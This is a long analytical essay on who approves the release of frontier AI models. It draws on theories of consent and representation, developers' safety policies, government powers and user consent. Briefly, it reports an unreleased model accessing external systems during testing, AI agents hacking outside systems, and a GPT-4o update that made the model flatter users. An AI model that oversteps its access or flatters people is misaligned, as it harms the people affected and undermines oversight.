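Answerability may even improve when the people affected do not sign off. An old legal maxim holds that someone who consents to a risk cannot complain of the injury, so a stakeholder who signs takes on some of the blame. A user organisation that approved the screens is in a poor position to sue over them. If the people affected never signed, the blame stays with those who did, provided somebody can hold them to account.

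Legitimacy is the part of a sign-off that is hard to replace. A surgeon who operates on a conscious adult without her consent commits an assault, even if the operation goes perfectly and she would have agreed to it. Her consent gives the surgeon permission to operate, which research into her wishes cannot do. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency, but only because they cannot ask her, waiting would harm her, and the treatment is for her own good. A model release rarely meets all three conditions, because the developer can usually wait and much of the benefit goes to people other than those it could not ask.

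### Why not ask everybody?

Unanimous approval would settle the matter of legitimacy, but it becomes practically impossible in large groups. Suppose each party approves with probability *p*, and that the approvals are independent, so that one party's answer tells you nothing about another's. The chance that all *n* parties approve is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.99, the results are:

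| Parties | Expected refusals | Chance that all approve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | About 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵ |

In a large group, the chance of unanimous approval is close to *e⁻ʳ*, where *r* is the expected number of refusals. For a 50% chance, *r* must be about 0.7, whether the group has a thousand members or a billion, and no product is popular enough to have so few expected refusals.

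The independence assumption is false, and dropping it makes unanimous approval more likely. People read the same news and dislike the same faults, so their answers tend to be correlated. Suppose half of all releases please everybody, while each party approves any release in the other half with probability 0.98. The average approval probability is still 0.99, but a thousand parties now approve unanimously about half of the time. This result depends on some releases having no opponents at all. If each party instead approves any release in the better half with probability 0.999 and any in the worse half with probability 0.981, a thousand parties approve unanimously about 18 percent of the time, and a million practically never do.

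Boehm's test of critical conditions has the same problem, because the same arithmetic applies to satisfaction. If a thousand people each count as success-critical and each wins independently with probability 0.99, nearly every system is a failure under Theory W. Boehm's projects avoided this by counting kinds of people, such as users or maintainers, instead of individuals. That keeps the number of parties small, but a group can then win while some of its members lose badly.

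The other option is to require approval from fewer than all the parties. If a thousand parties each approve independently with probability 0.99, at least 80 percent of them will almost always approve.

### Buchanan and Tullock on the price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out how much agreement a group should require. They divided the costs of any shared activity for one member of the group into two kinds. *External costs* are what the member expects to suffer because of other people's actions. *Decision-making costs* are what the member expects to spend on taking part, mostly the time and effort of reaching agreement.

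In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the book, both costs depend on how many members must agree before the group can act. External costs fall as that number rises, because fewer decisions will go against any given person. They reach zero at unanimity, since nobody would accept a loss they could block. Decision-making costs rise with the number, probably faster and faster. A rational member would choose the number that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

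Suppose that in a group of 100, a member's external costs are 100 − *n* dollars when *n* people must agree, and the decision-making costs are *n*²/100 dollars. The total is lowest at *n* = 50, where it is $75, while unanimity would cost $100. If the external costs double and the decision-making costs stay the same, the lowest point moves to *n* = 100. Buchanan and Tullock accordingly thought people would want something near unanimity for decisions that might take away their property or basic rights, but would settle for less on matters like fire hazards and mosquito-breeding places. By the same reasoning, a release that could ruin people needs wider agreement than one that could only annoy them.

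At the opposite extreme, any single member can act for the whole group. Their example is a town where anybody can order street repairs and everyone shares the bill through the property tax. Each resident gets most of the benefit of repairing their own street but pays only a small share of the cost, so the town spends far too much on roads. AI developers are in a similar position when each is free to release a model whose side effects fall on everybody.

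Decision-making costs rise so steeply near unanimity because of holdouts. When everyone must agree, each voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)" and can try to charge the whole value of the agreement for it. Suppose a zoning change would gain a landowner $100,000 and cost each of 20 neighbours $2,000. Fully compensating the neighbours would take $40,000, leaving $60,000 to share. But if all 20 must agree, two neighbours who insist on $50,000 each can block the deal.

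In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock described the "20 per cent protest rule" that some municipalities applied to such cases. An objection needed the support of a fifth of the nearby owners, which here means four people. The two holdouts would then have little reason to be stubborn, because the landowner could go ahead without their agreement. But the landowner could also go ahead without paying them even the $2,000 that each would really lose.

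Giving everyone a veto also makes it harder to learn their true win conditions, because people who can sell their consent have a reason to hide how little they would accept for it. An affected person without a veto may answer a researcher's questions more honestly, although people exaggerate to researchers as well.

Unanimity also favours whoever is content with things as they are. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter, discusses a factory whose smoke harms nearby residents. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that if the harm is real, everyone could agree to tax the residents and compensate the factory's owners for installing equipment to reduce the smoke. They are right, but the victims would be the ones paying. Requiring everyone's approval to release a model protects outsiders, but if the same requirement applies to withdrawing it, the developer is protected instead.

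They expected small groups of similar people to be able to require more agreement than large, varied groups. A simple majority takes 51 people in a population of 100 and 501 in a population of 1,000. People want a veto most in a deeply divided community, but giving everyone a veto is least practical there, so the book's advice is to decide fewer things collectively. This advice does not suit AI well. The people affected by a widely used model have very little in common, but if they make no collective decision about it, the developer decides alone and they are still affected.

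Buchanan and Tullock were more helpful about where the group should end. They thought it should keep growing as long as the costs that spill over its boundary exceed the extra cost of including more people. One family's decisions about schooling, for example, affect its neighbours, then the city, and very faintly a family on the other side of the country. Gotterbarn's method had no such stopping point for people who are "ethically remote" from a project. For a general-purpose model, though, we could only guess at both costs.

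Their best argument for accepting less than unanimity is that everybody might agree to it in advance. People choosing a rule for a long series of decisions do not know which ones will go against them. If they expect to win some and lose some, they could all consent to majority rule and accept the losses in order to get things decided. But this requires people's positions to change from one decision to the next. An applicant whom the same model marks down at every employer has no later wins to make up for her losses.

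### Agreement behind a veil

John Rawls dealt with this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by asking what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents, values or generation. He called this restriction the *veil of ignorance*. Nobody behind it can tailor the principles to suit themselves, so Rawls thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair. They would also agree without negotiating or holding out, because people who know nothing about their differences have nothing to bargain over.

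It is suspiciously easy for one person to work out alone what everybody would say, and people who have tried have reached different answers. Rawls concluded that people behind a veil of ignorance would first protect equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would then allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, giving each person an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that people would maximise average welfare.

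Suppose a model is worth $100 to each of 999,999 people and costs one person $1 million. If money stands in for welfare, the average gain is about $99, so Harsanyi's chooser approves the release. Someone reasoning as Rawls did would refuse because of the person who loses $1 million, unless every alternative left somebody even worse off. Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, not individual products, so applying the veil of ignorance to a software release extends his theory.

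T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, let people keep their knowledge of who they are. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. A person may object to a principle because of what it would do to someone in their position. That objection must be weighed against other individuals' objections to the alternatives, but small objections may not be added together to outweigh a large one.

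In Scanlon's example, Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station while a great many people are watching a World Cup match. The station can rescue him at once only by interrupting the broadcast, and if it waits until the match ends, he will suffer an hour of severe pain. Scanlon thought the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss comes close to his. By the same reasoning, we should compare the applicant's complaint about losing a job to faulty advice with one employer's complaint about having to check the advice by hand, not with the total time that all employers save.

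In effect, Scanlon gave everyone a veto they can use only if they have a good enough reason. A neighbour who demands $50,000 for a $2,000 loss does not have one. Boehm's test of critical conditions limits refusals in much the same way.

The test is hard to apply when harm is uncertain, as most harm from a release is. Suppose a model gives each of a billion people a modest benefit and a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. Each of them might reasonably accept that gamble beforehand. Afterwards, about a thousand people are ruined, and each has a far stronger complaint than any beneficiary would have had about going without the benefit. Philosophers who accept Scanlon's general approach disagree about whether to judge complaints before or after the outcome is known. A developer that judges them beforehand will find many more releases acceptable.

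### The veil applied to software

In *How Good Is Good Enough?* (1994), William Collins, Keith Miller, Bethany Spielman and Phillip Wherry applied Rawls's ideas to the software industry. Large programs always contain some errors, so a provider has to decide when a program is fit to release, and they wanted that decision to be fair to everyone it affected. They divided people into providers, buyers, users and the "penumbra", meaning everyone else the software affects. In a nuclear power plant, the engineers are users of the software, and the families living downwind are in the penumbra.

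They then imagined all four groups negotiating without knowing which one they would end up in, and arrived at three rules. The first forbids increasing harm to the least advantaged. The second forbids risking more harm in settings that are already risky. The third is a publicity test for difficult trade-offs between costs and benefits, under which people should make only decisions they could defend before an informed public. Because any negotiator might end up in the penumbra, the rules create duties to people who are not party to the sale.

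This supplies much of the ethical basis that Gotterbarn found missing from WinWin, and no one from the penumbra has to attend. But the rules are harder to apply than they look. Suppose a hospital buys a model that prevents ten medication errors for every new one it causes. Total harm falls, but the patient who suffers the new error would have been fine without the model. Whether the hospital has increased harm depends on whether it counts total errors or considers each patient separately. Harsanyi and Scanlon disagree over much the same question.

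In "Value-Based Software Engineering: Seven Key Elements and Ethical Considerations", Boehm (2006) cited both Rawls and Collins and colleagues. He used a case study to show how some of the seven elements could bring ethical considerations into a software team's daily practice. The element nearest to a sign-off is "Stakeholder Value Proposition Elicitation and Reconciliation", which means finding out what each stakeholder wants and settling the conflicts. Other elements include analysing the business case and continuously managing risks and opportunities.

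Rawls's method and Boehm's are hard to combine. A WinWin negotiation depends on people knowing who they are and saying what they stand to gain, which the veil hides from them. A team could perhaps first use the veil to decide which harms to the penumbra are off limits, then let the parties who are present bargain over the rest. This would answer Gotterbarn's complaint that everything in WinWin is negotiable, but the team would still have to imagine what the absent people would have said.

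### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anybody, because a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all." In his example, he owns a painting and would have accepted $100 for it on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. A buyer cannot fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday.

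The applicant could say the same to a developer who tells her she would have approved the model from behind the veil, because she did not approve it and now knows how it harmed her.

Dworkin also described what a hypothetical agreement is good for. Two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player says they would both have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed the possibility beforehand. Dworkin's point is that this imaginary agreement shows that throwing the hand in is so plainly fair that only somebody with a stake in the hand would object, but it does not commit the second player to anything.

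Rawls could accept most of this. He did not claim that anyone had ever made the agreement, and he thought its conditions mattered because they express ideas of fairness that people already hold. Hypothetical consent can therefore test whether a decision is fair without authorising it. If people who did not know their own position would have refused a release, the developer has a strong reason to stop. If they would have accepted it, the release is probably fair, but the developer still does not have the applicant's permission. The result also depends on who runs the test, and a developer's own staff, like the player who is about to win, know that they stand to gain.

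### What makes a proxy legitimate

The other substitute for a signature is a real person who acts for the absent one. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the standard account of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), starting with two formal views. On the *authorisation* view, which she traced to Thomas Hobbes, a representative is someone whom others have given the right to act for them, and whose acts then bind them. On the *accountability* view, a representative is someone who must eventually answer to the people represented, usually by facing re-election.

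Pitkin thought that neither authorisation nor accountability was enough. An authorised representative could ignore people's interests entirely and still count as representing them, and the accountability view concerns only what happens at the end of the term. She argued that representing people also means acting in their interest and being responsive to them. A representative may go against their wishes, but not regularly, and owes them an explanation when doing so. Acting in people's interest requires knowledge of their interests, which neither an election nor an appointment supplies. Boehm's five criteria for representatives cover authority and knowledge, but not accountability to the people they represent.

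Proxies for third parties tend to meet only some of these conditions. A charity that advises rejected job applicants knows a good deal about them, but none of them chose it. An elected minister has authority from the voters and can lose office, but may know nothing about hiring software. The analyst in Gotterbarn's method may understand the applicant's interests quite well, but answers only to the developer.

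Absent people can authorise a proxy indirectly, by voting for the legislature that appoints one. Accountability is harder, because they cannot punish a proxy they have never heard of. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein describes *surrogate accountability*, in which a third party, such as a court or a campaigning organisation, penalises the proxy on their behalf. This can work, but the third party has its own priorities and needs a reason to act. With people not yet born, knowledge is also a problem, because the decision may affect who comes to exist (the non-identity problem).

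Pitkin also examined an older defence of proxies not chosen by the people they represent. In the eighteenth century, the British politician Edmund Burke argued that a town without a member of Parliament could still have *virtual representation* if another place with the same interests elected one. Birmingham had no member, but Bristol did, and both depended on trade. Burke's argument relies on the Bristol member being unable to harm Birmingham's trade without harming Bristol's, so Birmingham does not need to authorise him.

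Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, showed in 1765 that virtual representation can fail when voters don't share the interests of the people they stand in for. Defenders of British taxes on the American colonies said that Parliament virtually represented the colonists. Dulany replied that English voters would not pay those taxes, and might even welcome them as a way to lower their own. A business customer that speaks for rejected applicants at a release review has a similar conflict. It will object to a model that turns away good candidates, because it wants to hire them, but it has much less reason to object to one that rejects people unfairly and saves it money. Burke himself did not think virtual representation could last long unless some members of the group had actual votes.

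## Who approves a new AI model today?

At the leading AI developers, a few executives decide whether to release a model, in some cases with their board's agreement. The developers' safety policies give neither business customers nor rejected applicants a role in the release review. Outside evaluators can test a model and governments can punish its developer, but hardly any of them can prevent a release.

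### A model's life as a spiral

Developers build a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, in stages that roughly match Boehm's.

| Stage | What the developer does | Closest match in Boehm's model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Trains small trial models and estimates what a larger one would cost and do | The cycles before Life Cycle Objectives |
| Pre-training | Has a neural network learn to predict enormous amounts of text and other data | The work that follows Life Cycle Architecture |
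| Post-training | Rewards the model for useful answers, completed tasks and safe behaviour | Repeated cycles, with each version as a prototype |
| Testing | Looks for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | The evidence for the last anchor point |
| Release | Offers the model to the public or to chosen customers | Initial Operational Capability |
| Updates | Changes the model or its safeguards | New cycles |
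| Retirement | Stops offering the model | The end of the life cycle |

Some of the clearest recent examples of an approval step came well before a release. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved the training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for security and alignment work. In Boehm's terms, both decisions were refusals by the developer to commit to the next cycle until the risks were smaller.

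Boehm's process fits AI development worst at the second anchor point, where every major risk should be gone or covered by a management plan. A developer can't meet this requirement before pre-training, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. In Boehm's poker analogy, the developer bets most of its chips before seeing its cards. A company that has already paid for a model also has a reason to judge it safe enough to sell.

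Boehm's stakeholders also reviewed an operating concept, which describes who will use the system and for what. The student film archive at USC could supply one. The developer of a general-purpose model can only guess at this, because customers work out many of the uses after release. If a model is released in January and an employer starts screening job applications with it in March, the applicants become affected parties only after the review that might have considered them. An AI release is partly a prototype in Boehm's sense, but other people can already use it on those applicants.

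Updates are another problem. Teams at TRW could turn down Boehm's tools if their products ran on the wrong operating system. Most people use AI models on the developer's servers, so a replacement reaches everyone at about the same time unless the developer keeps the old model available or phases in the change. If a model had a billion users, a fault that affected one in 10,000 of them would reach 100,000 people. Users of models with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces) can keep whichever version they like, but nobody can recall a dangerous one.

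### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect in July, the decision to approve a new model belongs to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who implements the policy.

The two executives rely mainly on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts draft it, other staff criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outside experts for comments. The executives then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

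The Trust is an independent body whose job is to hold Anthropic to its mission of benefiting humanity in the long term. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and that its trustees hold no equity in the company. Even if the Trust is a proxy for humanity, it appoints its own members. On Pitkin's account, it is independent and probably knowledgeable, but the people it is supposed to benefit have not authorised it and can't dismiss it.

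A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when *marginal risk* plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already impose so much. Buchanan and Tullock would have approved of seeking wider agreement when more is at stake, but the extra signatures still come from Anthropic's own governing bodies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, pointed out that a Risk Report also lets Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it then proceeds.

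Nobody outside the company has to approve a new model. Anthropic must commission an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

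These rules for choosing a reviewer are strict, but the review comes late. Anthropic sends the reviewer the nearly complete report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. In the ordinary procedure, the executives have already decided by then. Anthropic wrote that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

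The executives also answer a different question from Boehm's. They must explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, which is closer to Harsanyi's reasoning than to Theory W. The review covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, so a model could pass this review and still misjudge job applicants wherever employers use it.

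Anthropic can also change the rules. The two executives propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The rules have had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic had promised to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise because a developer that paused alone might let companies with weaker protections set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong safety argument. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

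That reasoning is plausible, but it gives competitors a large influence over a review they don't attend.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) stated that this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The committee members are at least somewhat separate from the executives who want to launch the product.

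Competitors' releases can also affect approval. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Some safety experts criticised the change, while others praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. eWeek reported that by August 2026 the company was preparing another version.

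OpenAI has meanwhile had to explain its practices to governments. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on input from external experts and on who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) presented the document as an account of how its existing practices fit Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

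Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also keeps the decision within the company. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google makes a model generally available only after a corporate governance body has accepted a safety case for each dangerous level of capability the model has reached. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. The bodies the framework gives as examples, including an AGI Safety Council, are all Google's own. A revision in September 2025 extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. This was sensible, since a model that does research inside the company can cause harm before its release.

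### The record for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Announcements*. They are the same underlying model. According to the launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

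The policy then in force gave the decision to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It did not require them to consult users, customers or the people customers might use the model on. Anthropic's most recent regular assessment, its *Risk Report* (August 2026), focused on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2". One section covers the review before internal deployment, and in another Claude reviews the risk assessment.

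Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They may well notice things that the staff miss, but the scaling policy gives them no vote on a release.

Whether this release required a full external review depended on a threshold that Anthropic interprets itself. A model is "highly capable" if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The threshold can be crossed if AI helps double the pace of progress. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scale grows ninefold, and doubling the pace means growing about 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years. Anthropic admitted in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

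Anthropic then reached two different conclusions about the threshold in two days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the technical report that accompanies the model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it wrote in a filing to investors that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

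As Zinner noted, both can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But the policy ties the external review requirement to highly capable *models*. Read literally, it lets Anthropic conclude that it has reached the threshold without having to get an external review of the model it has just released.

Anthropic filed the second document because it was about to sell shares to the public, and it began presenting the offering to investors the same day. Securities law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus, but a job applicant has no such claim over a misleading system card, although she may have more to lose from the model.

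### What governments can do

Government testing before release began in the United States and Britain as an arrangement between the developers and two public institutes, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) and the AI Security Institute (UK). The institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them in late 2024. They shared their findings with the developers but could not block a release. Two years later, Amodei was still asking Congress to make such testing mandatory.

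In the meantime the White House has relied on voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the Trump administration was considering giving them legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since an external audit is more than self-policing, but a company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks embarrassment.

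Some American states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They still don't need California's permission to release a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described New York law as also requiring safety frameworks and system cards.

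The law's definition of catastrophe leaves most people out. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose a model wrongly costs 100,000 applicants $20,000 each in wages. The $2 billion loss wouldn't count, because it is spread over many decisions and none of it is property damage.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

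These powers come from the EU's AI Act, which does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release. Under the act's accompanying code of practice, the developer makes the "systemic risk acceptance determination", a phrase OpenAI reused as a heading in its governance framework. The developer then sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can act against a model already on sale, and may do so in the investigations it reportedly plans into AI agents that hacked outside systems. But much of its initial information comes from the developer.

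The Commission's power to order a model off the market can still influence its release, because a developer that expects such an order has a reason to delay releasing the model. The effect is probably weaker for harms that take years to appear or are hard to trace to one model.

### What each approval is worth, and to whom

The developers' executives perform commitment and veto most fully of the five functions of a sign-off, because they can spend the company's money on the next model and can stop it. They are also accountable for the decision, but people outside the company can rely on that only as far as courts and regulators enforce it.

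| Who approves or reviews | Functions performed | Mainly for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Commitment, veto and some answerability | The company and its investors |
| Company boards and Anthropic's Trust | A veto in certain cases | The company, and humanity as the Trust understands its interests |
| Outside reviewers, embedded evaluators and government testers | Information | The developer, and the public when they publish |
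| California | Information and answerability | People at risk of a catastrophe |
| European Commission | Information, answerability and a veto after release | People in the European Union |

Evaluations provide more information about some harms than others. Evaluators who test whether a model helps people make biological weapons may do it very well, and everybody benefits if they find that it does. But this test doesn't reveal whether the model marks down job applicants with gaps in their careers. Boehm would call that a missing win condition, and a weapons expert is no more likely to notice it than a Windows user was to worry about the library's Macs.

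Legitimacy is missing from the table because none of these bodies has the affected people's permission. The Commission comes closest, because elected members of the European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the AI Act. A voter in Lyon has therefore indirectly authorised the Commission to act for her, but a woman in Lagos whose employer uses the same model has not. If the Commission forces the developer to fix the model everywhere, the woman in Lagos benefits too, though nobody had to consider her when making the decision.

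### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress take the final decision away from companies like his. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that defects can put the public at risk.

Stanton set out the five principles that Amodei wanted in legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
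- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before helping to build its successor.
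- Legislation would moderate the pace of AI progress across the industry.

Amodei suggested a speed limit in the form of a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. Amodei opposed a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits.

The power to block training is the most important part. A government that could only block releases would act after the developer had spent most of the money and perhaps started using the model internally. Blocking a training run would move the veto closer to Boehm's second anchor point, although the government would have weaker evidence that early. Amodei also wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The government would then have to answer for its refusals, which matters to developers and to patients waiting for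 a drug the model might help find.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*), in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators much more easily than a small competitor can, and it already does several of the things it wants Congress to require of everyone. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) similarly described Amodei as asking the government to apply his own regulations to all frontier companies, and reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

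But a company may support rules it can live with for reasons other than regulatory capture. Under the proposal, the government could block Anthropic's models too, even as the company was trying to justify itself to new shareholders. Exempting small developers would also answer part of the objection, and Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. An earlier episode, in which Anthropic drafted the thresholds itself, is stronger evidence for Sacks's worry.

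In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's definition of catastrophe uses the same figures, so Anthropic did not invent them. But the draft would have overridden a good deal of state law, and for that reason Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Someone protected by a state's employment or consumer law could be worse off if a federal bill about catastrophes replaced that law. That would depend on how narrowly Congress wrote the override, and Anthropic had argued in June that states should keep control of matters such as consumer protection.

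Congress may consider the question in 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

If Congress does nothing, developers could in theory approve one another's models. Each knows the technology and has good reason to doubt the others' safety claims. But each also has a strong incentive to object to a safe model, to avoid losing customers to it.

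Antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from making such decisions together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked antitrust experts about an exemption, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

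Anthropic's conditional promise to match its competitors' safeguards may avoid the antitrust problem, because the company can keep it without talking to them. If every developer adopted the same rule, they would all show restraint without having agreed to. A plaintiff might still argue that such a public promise is an invitation to collude. The approach would also fail if even one competitor refused to take part, which is why Amodei wants a law.

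The people who brought the suit are users who believe slower AI development would harm them as customers. In Boehm's terms, faster progress is one of their win conditions. A review that gave users a say would have to hear from them as well as from people who want the next model delayed.

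## Can users approve a model?

Of the parties with no place at the release review, users are the closest to the project. The developer can email them, sees what they ask the model to do, and takes money from some of them. It could argue that they show their approval in other ways, by accepting the terms of service, rating the model's answers highly, and continuing to use it.

### Accepting the terms

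Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts the company's terms of service. Of the five functions of a sign-off, acceptance mainly serves as commitment, because the user agrees to follow the company's rules and perhaps to pay. It also affects answerability, mostly in the company's favour, since such terms usually limit what users can claim if something goes wrong.

The company learns nothing about users' win conditions when they click to accept its terms. A novelist and an accountant click the same button, whatever each wants from the product, and neither can change the terms. Boehm's stakeholders could propose another option when they disliked a clause, but a chatbot user can only go without the product.

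Most people who accept terms of service don't know what they have agreed to. The communication scholars Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and about 98 percent missed the clause.

Even a careful reader of the terms of service would learn little about the model, because the terms cover a service whose underlying model the company can change. Someone who signed up in 2024 to use OpenAI's GPT-4o had in effect accepted whatever OpenAI later put in its place. A surgical patient, by contrast, consents to a particular operation after hearing about its risks.

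Users and companies also disagree about what the terms permit. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### Rating the answers

Ratings are far more informative. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI sometimes asks them to choose between two answers. The company uses this feedback in training, where it helps determine which answers the model learns to produce. OpenAI also uses the feedback in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version before launch.

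Unlike acceptance of the terms, a rating can be negative. But no number of thumbs-down ratings forces the company to stop a launch. A thumbs-up means only that a user liked one answer, not that they want to replace their current model with one that always answers this way.

In April 2025, OpenAI treated the first kind of approval as if it were the second. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been keeping the model from flattering people.

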